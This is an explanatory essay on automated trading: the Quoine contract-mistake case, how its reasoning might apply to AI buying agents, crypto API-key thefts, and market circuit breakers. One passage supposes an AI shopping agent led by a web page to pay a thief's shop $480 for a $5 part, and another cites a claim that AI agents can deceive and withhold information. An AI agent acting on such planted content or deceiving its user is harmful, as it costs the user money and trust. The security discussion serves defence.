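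The difficulty for Quoine was that the programs made the contracts at 11:52 p.m. and no one knew about them until the next day. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Since such a program does only what its programmer has set it to do, the majority of the judges looked at what the programmer knew.

They also decided that what the program's writer or operator knows counts at any point from the writing of the program until the contract forms. Someone who innocently writes a program, later discovers that it is profiting from other people's mistakes, and deliberately leaves it running can therefore lose the profits.

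The court had to decide whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of that. The majority decided that he had not, because he knew a sale at 10 bitcoin was possible but thought it unlikely and had not considered in any detail how it might happen.

The majority gave another reason, which would have defeated the main version of the defense even if Boonen had known more. A mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns a term of the contract. The borrowers' orders were to buy at the best available price, and they did. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the contract.

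### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that Quoine's terms did not allow it to cancel the trades. He would still have let Quoine undo them, because he thought the majority had asked the wrong question about mistake.

Under the majority's test, Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, which is impossible, or believe that every conceivable sale at 10 bitcoin must be an error. Mance objected that both versions ignore the state of the market on the night, which is normally central to deciding whether someone knew of a mistake. If a seller quotes a price "per pound" when they mean "per piece," a buyer who knows the market will recognize the slip. Mance did not think the parties' use of computers justified leaving such facts out.

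Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. If that trader would immediately have seen a fundamental error, a court should be able to set the contract aside. The test is hypothetical, but it doesn't require guessing what two people would have negotiated if they had met. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2's Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown." The majority gave the e-mail little weight because he sent it after the contracts had formed, and they thought it showed surprise rather than a plan. Mance thought it showed what any trader would have concluded on seeing the trades.

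Mance also answered objections to reversing the trades. Quoine had been careless, he reasoned, but so are most people who make mistakes, and a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same breakdown. Quoine could have written better terms, but so could most people whom the law of mistake protects. To protect innocent third parties, he would have made the contracts voidable, meaning valid until a court sets them aside. A court could then leave them in place if B2C2's software had already sold the bitcoin to someone else. (It had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges, but B2C2 did not argue that this prevented the reversal.) Mance thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall after realizing that it came from a major error.

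The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had kept no right to review the results. In their view, a court should not add a final check that the parties had left out.

Mance's test seems to give the fairer result here, but it would be harder to apply to less extreme prices. The same forced liquidation included trades at up to 1 bitcoin, or 25 times the usual rate, which most traders would probably also call an error. But a trader might attribute a price of 0.05 bitcoin, only 25% above the usual rate, to a quiet market near midnight. A published price band avoids this argument because everyone can see the cutoff in advance.

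### An AI agent whose output nobody foresaw

Thorley limited his ruling to programs with "no mind of their own" and expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence. Asking whether an AI agent is deterministic isn't enough, because a language model with its randomness turned off might give the same output for the same input every time without anyone having decided what that output should be. The majority could look to Boonen because he had typed in the number 10 himself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that the ruling relies on a close match between what a person intended and what the software did, which courts can't assume for complex AI agents.

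It is also unclear who counts as the programmer of an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may build the application, and the user writes the instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain camera if it finds a good price. At 3 a.m., a shop lists the $2,000 camera for $20 by mistake, and the agent buys it. A person who saw that price would probably know it was wrong, as the buyers of the printers did. But the user is asleep, and the model's developer has never heard of the shop. If a court considers only what these people knew, the shop may have to deliver the camera.

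Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had raised this kind of objection to the trial ruling, arguing that people who trade through software might escape the law of mistake altogether. The majority answered that courts could still examine the programmer's knowledge and motives. That answer is much weaker when the programmer did not choose the price. Mance's test would still work, because it depends on what a reasonable buyer would have thought of a $20 camera.

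The agent's log might contain the sentence "this price is probably an error," and a court would then have to decide whether that sentence counts as anyone's knowledge. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that it is no longer accurate to describe such systems as machines that simply follow their programming, since they can deceive people and withhold information. It also cites a proposal by the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin to judge AI agents by objective standards because they lack intentions. Their proposal is fairly close to Mance's approach.

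If the agent makes the opposite error and pays $2,000 for a $20 camera, the majority's approach would require the user to show that the seller knew of a mistake about the terms before the user could cancel. But if the agent agreed to the listed price, the user's mistake may have been to assume that the agent would work properly, much as the borrowers assumed that the exchange would. The user would probably have to pay unless the seller accepts returns or consumer law lets the user cancel.

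The ruling's point about timing is easier to apply to AI agents. A user who notices that an agent keeps buying from a shop with a broken price list, and lets it continue, has the kind of knowledge the majority said would count. An approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it, gives the user a chance to see the price before the contract forms. A court can then ask what the user knew, as it would for any other sale.

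Agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, offers another approach. Quoine had asked the trial court to treat trading programs as legal agents, but Thorley declined to decide the question. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that when a human agent discloses whom they represent and has actual or apparent authority, the contract is between the person they represent and the third party. Apparent authority is what an outsider can reasonably believe the agent is authorized to do. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, a user who had privately told an agent to spend no more than $500 might still owe a seller $2,000, because the seller could not have known about the limit.

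A user who tells a seller that "the agent did it" is unlikely to escape responsibility. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada made much the same argument, claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether a person or a program had produced it.

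A user bound by a bad contract may still be able to recover the loss from someone else. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for unintended AI harms. The taskforce concluded that existing English law can generally deal with them, though the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the statement is non-binding guidance. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

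That might help someone whose agent made a purchase that nobody could have predicted. But Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that a contract, such as the one between an AI provider and its user, will often have already allocated the risk. For someone trading through an agent, these contracts include the broker's terms and any disclaimers in them.

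## Reports of theft through stolen API keys

Restricting an API key to trading doesn't protect an account's balance, because a thief who controls the account's orders can make it buy from the thief at an inflated price. The borrowers on Quoine made the same kind of purchase by accident, paying 250 times the usual price for ether.

### How a thief gets paid without a withdrawal

Suppose a victim has $10,000 on a crypto exchange and a thief has the victim's trade-only key. The thief, who also has an account on the exchange, offers $100 worth of coins for $10,000 and uses the key to make the victim's account buy them. The victim is left with $100 worth of coins, and the thief can withdraw the $10,000 from their own account.

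An exchange fills the cheapest offers first, so anyone selling the same coin for less than the thief gets the victim's money first. Thieves therefore prefer coins that few people trade, but they still usually lose some of the money to other sellers. CryptoSlate's *On-chain data reveals Binance US, Bittrex also targeted by API attack* points out that this loss probably doesn't bother them much, because they are trading with someone else's money.

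### Two minutes of trading on Binance

On March 8, 2018, Binance reported that thieves had used imitations of its website to collect customers' login details (Binance, 2018). The phishing began in early January and peaked around February 22. The thieves created an API key on each account they got into, then did nothing until March 7.

That afternoon, they used the keys to place many market orders for Viacoin, a little-traded coin, within two minutes. They had deposited Viacoin in 31 other accounts in advance, and they sold it from those accounts at the top of the resulting price spike. The thieves immediately tried to withdraw the proceeds, but Binance's risk software had already halted all withdrawals from the exchange in response to the strange trading, so they got nothing out. Binance also froze the Viacoin they had deposited.

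One victim, a supply chain consultant named Sushant Sarin, told the technology site Motherboard that someone had sold all the smaller coins in Sarin's account and spent the proceeds on Viacoin at 0.025 bitcoin each. Sarin's balance fell from 0.55 bitcoin to 0.04, a loss of about $5,000. According to Motherboard, Viacoin peaked at about 100 times its earlier price. If the purchase was at the peak, the Viacoin was worth about $50 at the earlier price.

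Sarin had not been using Binance's API, which fits Binance's explanation that the thieves created the keys themselves. People who have never run a bot can therefore lose money this way too. Choosing a key's permissions carefully doesn't protect a customer whose login has been stolen.

On the day of the theft, Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the exchange would reverse the irregular trades, as CoinDesk's *'All Funds Are Safe'* (2018) reported. In a statement the next day, Binance said it could not reverse trades in which victims had bought Viacoin or other coins from ordinary traders uninvolved in the theft. It also said that "no funds have been stolen." This was true in that no funds had been withdrawn from the exchange, but some customers were left holding overpriced Viacoin.

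Binance did not say how many customers were in that position or how much they lost. It then offered the equivalent of $250,000 for information leading to the thieves' arrest and set aside $10 million for future bounties, according to Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018).

Binance had an obvious interest in blaming phishing instead of its own security, and no outside investigator checked its version of events as the Singapore courts checked Quoine's. But the Viacoin price spike was public, and the victims' posts describe the same sequence of trades.

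### Keys left in public

Three years later, researchers at the security news site CyberNews searched public code repositories, where programmers share their work, for exchange API keys that people had published by mistake. Paganini reported that more than 90% of the keys they found allowed trading and none allowed withdrawals. The accounts held about $5,000 each on average and more than $1 million in total, which implies around 200 accounts. The largest held $154,000.

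These users had at least kept the exchanges' default setting, which blocked withdrawals through the API. The stolen keys that CyberNews saw for sale on criminal forums did not allow withdrawals either, but criminals there were offering to extract up to 80% of an account's balance in return for a share. CyberNews tested the methods on its own Binance account and found that permission to trade was enough to extract funds.

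The test is good evidence that the theft is possible, but the 80% figure comes from criminals' advertisements. The 90% figure may not hold for bot users in general, because everyone in that group had published a secret key by mistake. CyberNews also did not establish how many of the accounts had been robbed.

### 3Commas denies a leak, then confirms one

A user who keeps a key on a home computer can at least try to protect it. Many people instead give their keys to a company that runs bots for them. One such company, 3Commas, was involved in one of the largest disputes about stolen keys.

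On October 20, 2022, 3Commas learned that someone was using API keys connected to its service to make unauthorized trades in a coin called DMG on the exchange FTX. 3Commas and FTX investigated together and found fake 3Commas websites that collected users' keys. By October 23, 3Commas was blaming phishing, according to The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited* (2022). The company thought malware or browser extensions might also have played a part.

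3Commas said there was "no possibility" that the keys had leaked from its own systems, because some of the victims had never been its customers. Those thefts show that the thieves had another source of keys, but they don't rule out a leak from 3Commas as well. The investigation was also not independent, because Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX, had helped lead a $37 million funding round for 3Commas a month earlier.

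FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, offered the victims up to $6 million in compensation. He called it a "one-time thing" because the fake websites had imitated a company other than FTX, according to The Block's *FTX will compensate phishing victims up to $6 million, says Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks later.

CryptoSlate reported that the research groups X-explore and WuBlockchain had concluded from blockchain records that the FTX attackers also took 1,053 ether from Binance US between October 13 and 17, and 301 ether from the exchange Bittrex on October 23 and 24. The Binance US theft began a week before 3Commas learned of the trades on FTX.

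By December 8, a trader known as CoinMamba was complaining of losses on Binance through a key given to 3Commas. Both companies refused to reimburse the trader, saying it was impossible to verify that anyone had stolen the key, and Binance later suspended the account, according to Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak*. An exchange sees a valid signature whether a thief uses the key or a dishonest customer stages a theft, which the customer could do by trading money into a friend's account and then asking for compensation.

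Around the same time, screenshots of what looked like leaked 3Commas keys were circulating on social media. Yuriy Sorokin, co-founder and chief executive of 3Commas, said the screenshots were fake and urged affected users to go to the police.

ZachXBT, a pseudonymous blockchain investigator, confirmed 44 cases of theft with losses of $14.8 million, an average of about $336,000 each, after verifying the victims' identities and ownership of the accounts. A group of traders put the losses at about $22 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022). Adding the two totals would probably count some losses twice. Both are also likely to miss people with small losses, who have less reason to join a victims' group or prove their identity to an investigator.

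On December 28, an anonymous Twitter user published a set of keys, said they were a tenth of the total stolen, and promised to release the rest. SiliconANGLE put the number published at 100,000. Zhao told anyone who had ever given 3Commas a key, from any exchange, to disable it immediately. Sorokin then confirmed the data were genuine and said 3Commas had asked Binance, KuCoin and other exchanges to revoke every key connected to its service.

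The confirmation showed that keys had leaked from 3Commas, but not how. The company said it had looked for evidence of an inside job and found none. Phishing may still have played a part in October, since the fake websites existed and some victims had apparently never used 3Commas. Different victims may well have lost their keys in different ways.

3Commas also disclosed that it had been removing technical employees' access to its infrastructure since November 19. It was therefore guarding against an internal leak almost three weeks before CoinMamba's complaint, while still telling customers the problem lay elsewhere. Ten weeks passed between the first alert and the request to revoke the keys. During that time, customers who believed the company's explanation had little reason to delete their keys.

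### Telegram bots with access to wallets

Some bots trade from a user's own crypto wallet instead of an exchange account. Several popular ones run inside the messaging app Telegram, where the user types a command and the bot makes the trade. The bot's operator typically holds the wallet's private key so that the bot can do this.

In the first two large thefts, from users of Maestro and Unibot, the attackers didn't need private keys. Both bots sent trades through a router contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that users had approved to move certain coins out of their wallets. Both routers had a flaw that let anyone send those coins to their own wallet.

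Maestro lost more than 280 ether of its users' money, about $500,000, in October 2023. According to The Block's *Maestro Telegram bot suffers a contract exploit* (2023), Maestro disabled the router about half an hour after the breach became known and promised refunds.

Unibot released its faulty router on October 28, days after the Maestro theft. On October 31, an attacker took coins worth around $640,000 over about nine hours. Revoke.cash's *Unibot Hack* puts the cost of Unibot's refunds at about $1.78 million, nearly three times the amount stolen, with most of the money spent buying back the lost coins. Unibot also revoked approvals on users' behalf and sent ether to wallets that couldn't afford the transaction fee.

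Unibot abandoned the router without repairing it. Any approval that a user never revoked is still dangerous, even if the user stopped using the bot years ago. Revoke.cash has a commercial reason to give this warning, because it sells a service that revokes approvals automatically, but the warning follows from how approvals work.

Banana Gun, another Telegram bot, had nearly 279,000 users when thieves took $3 million from 11 of them in September 2024. The victims were experienced traders well known online, and the thieves seem to have made the transfers by hand. The Block's *Banana Gun promises to refund $3 million stolen from impacted users* (2024) reports that the company traced the theft to a probable weakness in the system that handled its Telegram messages. The company promised full refunds from its own treasury and added a two-hour delay and a second login check for transfers.

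A much larger theft hit DEXX, a trading platform of the same kind, on November 16, 2024, when thieves took more than $21 million from nearly 1,000 people. In *Exclusive Interview with DEXX Founder* (Fu, 2024), the founder, Roy, admitted that the team's mismanagement had let users' private keys leak and said that "the responsibility lies entirely with us." Roy denied that the theft was an inside job and disputed users' claims that DEXX had kept the keys unencrypted on its servers. An admission like this is more believable than a denial, but Roy had a reason to blame management rather than the platform's design, because the team hoped to reopen it.

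According to Coinlive, the security company SlowMist sorted 984 DEXX victims by the size of their losses. Two-thirds of them (656) lost less than $10,000, and only three lost more than $500,000. These figures give a better picture of ordinary users' losses than ZachXBT's 44 cases because SlowMist had collected over 1,100 reports and removed the duplicates.

Whether victims get their money back depends heavily on whether the company can afford to repay them. Almost a month after the theft, DEXX had paid nothing. It planned to record each loss as a debt and repay it after raising money from outside investors. Roy said DEXX earned $300,000 to $400,000 a day in busy periods, so the loss was roughly two months of revenue at that rate.

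### Forgotten wallets and other thefts in 2026

In September 2026, someone began emptying thousands of wallets created by LootBot, a Telegram bot that collects free coins that crypto projects give away and keeps the keys to the wallets it makes. The median wallet had not sent anything for almost three years, according to the blockchain data company Bitquery, and the thief was taking money from about 20 wallets a minute. The keys still worked, though many of the owners had probably forgotten about the bot.

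A key can also leak from a company the user has never heard of. In October, someone broke into Railway, a service that runs customers' apps and bots on its servers, and may have read passwords and keys stored there. Stone (2026), in *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets*, reports that the researcher Taylor Monahan linked the breach to about $371,000 taken from more than 200 wallet addresses. Railway has not confirmed the link. The attacker seemed to be looking for keys to AI services, but customers had stored wallet keys in the same place.

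In November, Lighter, a decentralized crypto exchange, said that a leaked API key had caused an incident on one trader's account. EconoTimes' *Lighter Ties One Trader's Account Incident to a Leaked API Key* reported that a mistake in how signatures were generated had let an attacker work out API keys. CoinLab's *Lighter hack explained* estimates that the attacker drained $15.48 million from two market makers, but the figure is uncertain, and Lighter's own explanation concerned only one trader. If the estimate is right, the two accounts lost more than all 44 of the 3Commas customers whose cases ZachXBT had confirmed.

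### What each restriction would have stopped

Withholding withdrawal rights is still worthwhile because it forces a thief to trade, which takes more preparation and loses some of the money to other traders. The money also stays on the exchange briefly, in accounts that the exchange can freeze. Binance could stop the 2018 theft only because the thieves had to withdraw their proceeds through those 31 accounts.

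A thief can't use a key from another computer if it works only from listed internet addresses. If someone had copied an exchange key from Railway's servers, such a list would have stopped them from using it elsewhere. The list doesn't help if the thief can give orders through the bot service, because those orders come from an approved address. It also wouldn't have helped Binance's phishing victims, because the thieves created their own keys. Owners can't restrict a wallet's private key this way, so it works from anywhere.

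Expiry dates would have helped most with forgotten keys. An API key that stopped working after 90 days without use would be useless to someone who stole it three years later, though the private keys to LootBot's wallets had no such setting. A security executive quoted by Paganini recommends replacing API keys every quarter, but that wouldn't have been often enough for most of the Binance victims, because the theft came only 13 days after the phishing peaked. Replacing a key also doesn't help if the user then gives the new one to a company that is still leaking keys, as a careful 3Commas customer might have done in November 2022.

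Revoking keys quickly can therefore matter more than replacing them on a schedule, but the company that loses a key often can't revoke it. 3Commas had to ask the exchanges to revoke the keys. Jason Kent, a security specialist interviewed by SiliconANGLE, said this made the cleanup difficult because the exchanges had not been breached themselves and were less eager to act.

An exchange can act quickly. After Syscoin, another little-traded coin, sold at 96 bitcoin on Binance in July 2018, Binance deleted every API key and told users to make new ones, according to Finance Magnates' *Binance Briefly Halted Trading After Syscoin Traded for $626,000*. Deleting every key also stops honest bots, including any that are managing loans. An exchange that recorded which service each key was for could delete only the keys given to the affected service.

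Limiting a key to a list of permitted coins deals more directly with the thief's trick. Suppose a key can trade only bitcoin, and other people are offering $5 million of it within 1% of the usual price. A thief who uses a $10,000 account to buy bitcoin can't make the victim overpay by more than 1%, or about $100, because the exchange fills cheaper offers first. Most of that $100 would go to other sellers. The thief could still waste the victim's money on trading fees by buying and selling repeatedly, but would gain almost nothing.

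Such a list would have blocked the purchases of Viacoin and DMG. X-explore similarly criticized the exchanges for keeping many coins listed after hardly anyone was trading them. Even a well-known coin can be hard to buy on a particular exchange, as Quoine's empty order book showed, so the list works best with a price band. The exchange has to enforce both, because a thief with the key can bypass limits in the bot's code by sending orders directly.

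A delay on withdrawals gives people time to notice a theft, but it has to apply to the account from which the money is withdrawn. No money was withdrawn from the victims' Binance accounts, so a delay on those accounts would have achieved nothing. Binance's halt on withdrawals worked because it covered every account, including those that had received the money, but it also made honest customers wait.

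Banana Gun's two-hour delay should help against a thief who sends commands through its Telegram bot, if the user is awake to see a warning. It probably wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the private keys, as at DEXX, because the thief could send the coins over the blockchain without using the bot.

### An AI agent that is allowed to buy

An AI agent that is allowed to buy things can pay anyone, unless something else limits who it can pay. Suppose a user gives an agent a card with a $500 limit and asks it to find a replacement part for a dishwasher. The agent reads a web page that recommends a shop run by a thief, and pays the shop $480 for a part worth $5. The thief gets the money even though the agent can't send money to a bank account.

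The thief in this example didn't steal a credential. The agent used its own card, from its usual address, with the user's permission, so a fixed address or an expiry date would have made no difference. The $500 limit would have prevented a larger loss. A list of approved shops would have prevented the payment, but would have made the agent less useful for finding a part that only an unfamiliar shop sells.

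The list also has to identify who receives the money. On a large online marketplace, thousands of independent sellers may take payment under the marketplace's name, so a card company that approves payments to the marketplace would also approve payments to a thief selling there. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to apply the limit, or the user would have to restrict the agent to named sellers.

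CryptoSlate notes that a bot making rapid trades can't wait for a person to approve each one. An agent that shops twice a week could at least get its user's approval before paying someone new. The user would then need to check only a few unfamiliar payees, not every routine purchase.

Even a credential that can pay only one company needs a spending limit, because thieves can use what it buys without receiving any cash. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that thieves used an API key stolen from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for three weeks and consumed $600,000 of AI credits. The spending averaged almost $29,000 a day. A cap of $2,000 a day would have kept the loss to about $42,000, provided that METR could do its own work within the cap.

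## Market records of price crashes and circuit breakers

A daily cap limits what one program can spend, but it can't protect the user from a price collapse caused by many programs selling at once. Price records show several such crashes, both in markets that paused trading and in markets that didn't. They cover all the trades, including those of people who never complained, but rarely show who placed an order or why, so we mostly depend on exchanges and regulators for that information.

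### How one sale triggers the next

Suppose buyers on a small exchange have bid for 20 coins at $100 and ten at each of $97, $93, $85 and $60. Ana, Ben and Cleo each own ten coins and have set stop-loss orders at $97, $94 and $90 respectively. Someone else then sells 30 coins with a market order.

| Order | Stop price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Original sale, 30 coins | none | $100 for 20 coins, $97 for 10 |
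| Ana, 10 coins | $97 | $93 |
| Ben, 10 coins | $94 | $85 |
| Cleo, 10 coins | $90 | $60 |

The original sale lowers the price from $100 to $97, which triggers Ana's order. Her coins sell to the next buyer at $93. That trade triggers Ben's order, which then triggers Cleo's. The price ends at $60, although the original sale lowered it by only 3%.

A price band that refused trades below $90 would have interrupted this chain of sales. Ana would still have sold at $93, but Ben's order would have had to wait, and Cleo's would not have been triggered. If a new buyer had then offered $96, Ben would have received $11 more per coin. If the coin's value had really fallen to $60, the band would only have delayed Ben's loss.

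On June 21, 2017, someone placed a market order to sell several million dollars' worth of ether on GDAX, an exchange owned by Coinbase. The order pushed the price from $317.81 to $224.48, a fall of 29.4%, according to a statement by GDAX's head, Adam White, quoted in *Ethereum Flash Crash Causes ETH to Temporarily Trade as Low as $0.10* (Mizrahi, 2017). The drop set off about 800 stop-loss orders and forced liquidations, and ether briefly traded at $0.10.

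Someone with ten ether and a stop-loss order at $300 might have expected to get about $3,000. At the lowest price, they would have received $1. A stop-limit order with a minimum price of $250 would probably have sold the ether for about $2,500 as the price recovered. Customers facing forced liquidation couldn't set a minimum, and neither could the borrowers on Quoine.

GDAX halted trading only after the crash. White said the exchange's software had worked as intended and that the trades were final under its rules. Two days later, GDAX reversed its position. *Coinbase to Pay Back Ethereum Flash Crash Losses* (Roberts, 2017) reported that GDAX would use company money to restore the accounts of customers whose stop-loss orders or forced liquidations had gone through in the crash. People who had bought ether cheaply could keep it.

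The payment avoided a dispute like the one that followed Quoine's cancellations, because neither side of the trades lost money. But it was voluntary and came from a company that could afford it, so the next customer to lose money this way could not count on being repaid. Some people on social media called it a bailout that set a bad precedent.

### A five-second pause in the 2010 Flash Crash

US markets had a much larger crash on May 6, 2010, and trading did pause in part of the market. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, described the crash that September.

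At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 stock index. The program's target selling rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The fund group's program sold contracts at 9% of trading volume, on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. If volume rises this way from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, a program following the 9% rule raises its sales from 900 a minute to 9,000, even though hardly anyone new wants to own the contracts.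 The fund group's program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its "stop logic" is designed for the kind of chain that caught Ana, Ben and Cleo, and pauses the market when the next round of triggered stop orders would push the price outside a set range. In its response to the report, quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME said traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause.

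When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise because buyers had come back. It can't have risen because the fund stopped selling, since the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual stocks had no comparable pause at the time, and some kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their levels shortly before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but a customer's sale at 50% below the earlier price still stood.

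In a speech that September, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that individual investors' stop-loss orders worth more than $2 billion had probably been triggered between 2:30 and 3:00. She calculated that if, for illustration, those orders had sold at an average of 10% below the closing price, the investors would have lost over $200 million.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one crash can't prove it. Stocks and futures differ in many ways besides the pause, and CME had an interest in its own system looking good. Fake orders were also depressing prices alongside the fund's program. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large fake sell orders in the E-mini, including on that day. An advisory committee to US regulators thought the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, warned that five seconds might be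 too short if traders had major news to absorb. In May 2010, traders had little to work out except that the price was wrong.

### One client's software on Binance.US

On October 21, 2021, bitcoin fell 88% within seconds to $8,200 on the crypto exchange Binance.US. The exchange said an institutional client had reported a bug in the client's trading algorithm and had since fixed it, according to The Block's *Binance.US blames bitcoin flash crash to $8,200 on a bug*. The exchange did not name the client.

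The research company K33 (2021) found that 550 bitcoin changed hands in 13 seconds, compared with 0.74 in a typical 13-second period that morning. K33 also wondered whether someone had meant to sell at $82,000 but entered $8,200. Only the exchange and its client could confirm the cause.

The order was about 740 times the usual volume, at about an eighth of the usual price. A pre-trade limit on either volume or price would have rejected it without anyone having to know why the client's software had sent it.

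### How US stocks pause now

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced a system called limit-up/limit-down, which combines a price band with a trading pause for each stock. The band is centred on the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, it extends 5% either side of that average for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10% for most other shares above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

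A large company's stock that has averaged $40 can trade only within a band of $38 to $42. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $38, traders have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw the orders at that price. If they don't, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for at least five minutes, then reopens with an auction that matches as many orders as possible at a single price. A stop-loss order at $39 can still trigger, but it can't sell below $38 until the band moves or the stock reopens. Because the band follows the market, the stock can still fall steadily over an hour.

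A separate rule halts the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The index reached the 7% level four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

These rules are for stocks and don't cover crypto exchanges. A similar halt on crypto exchanges, triggered by a 7% fall, would come too late for many people trading with borrowed money. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, found in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* that some platforms let customers, including retail users, trade with up to 150 times leverage. At that level, a fall of about 0.67% wipes out the customer's stake. At 20 times leverage, a 5% fall does.

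### When pauses have made things worse

SEC staff counted 1,278 limit-up/limit-down trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds on the morning of August 24, 2015. Most of these securities were funds, which hold a basket of stocks and trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying the fund when it trades below that value and selling the stocks inside it. They can't do this safely if some of those stocks are paused or have no reliable price. That morning, several funds fell much further than the stocks they held, and some were paused repeatedly.

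Part of the problem was that many stocks had opened late in an already falling market. But pausing each security separately also broke the link between prices that traders relied on. The exchanges later changed how stocks reopen, so that a pause continues if the auction doesn't produce a price within set bounds.

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect in January 2016 and was triggered by moves in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A 5% move halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming, its loss reached 7%. The same thing happened on January 7, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

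The two levels were close together, so when trading resumed after a 5% fall, traders knew that a further drop of two percentage points would leave them unable to sell until the next day. Anyone who had planned to sell that afternoon had a reason to sell immediately.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, describes how traders who might otherwise spread their orders over time bring them forward as a trading halt gets closer, which makes the price more volatile and the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

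In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reach a similar result through a different mechanism in a mathematical model. Their model has optimistic and pessimistic investors, and the optimists borrow to hold more stock. Because the optimists can't reduce their borrowed positions while the market is closed, they have to give them up by the time it closes. The pessimists must then hold more of the stock, which they will do only at a lower price. The circuit breaker therefore lowers the price even before it is triggered, and this effect is stronger near the threshold.

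The size of the effect in practice is less clear. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier findings on price limits as contradictory, and its own analysis of Chinese stocks suggests that trading becomes calmer near the limit. A working group of US exchanges and brokers studied the March 2020 halts and concluded in 2021 that they had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group included the organizations that run the system, and no one can know what would have happened without the halts. Still, the S&P 500 did not trigger the 13% halt on any of the four days, whereas the Chinese index reached its second level both times.

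*Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in the crash of 1987 and also some of the largest total losses. This is weak evidence that circuit breakers cause losses, because it covers only three countries, and countries with unstable markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules. It does suggest that a trading halt can't do much to prevent losses if the bad news still holds 15 minutes later.

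### The liquidations of October 10, 2025

The largest crypto crash on record began when Donald Trump escalated the trade war with China. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* describes his post at 4:50 p.m. New York time on October 10, 2025, after US stock markets had closed, announcing an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Crypto exchanges trade around the clock, so their prices started falling immediately and, by Binance's account, reached their lowest point about half an hour later.

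Payment Expert (2026) reports that the BIS put direct losses from the automated liquidations at at least $19 billion. Data companies gave a similar figure for the size of the positions that exchanges closed. If the BIS figure also measures position size, customers lost less than $19 billion, because a position bought with borrowed money is larger than its owner's stake.

In a later review, Binance blamed the news, heavy borrowing and a shortage of buyers, according to Cryptonewz's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026). Automated risk controls had reduced market makers' trading as prices fell. Offers to buy almost disappeared on several large exchanges, so small forced sales moved prices a long way.

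It would be natural to assume that each forced sale caused the next, as on GDAX. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, tested this on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade and forced sale. The study uses a branching ratio, λ, which is how many dollars of further forced selling an average dollar of forced selling sets off. An initial forced sale of *V* dollars then leads to a total of

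*V* + λ*V* + λ²*V* + … = *V* / (1 − λ)

provided that λ is below 1. With λ at 0.5, $100 of forced selling becomes $200. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, each sale of ten coins set off another sale of ten coins. That is a ratio of 1, and the chain ended only because no more stop-loss orders were left.

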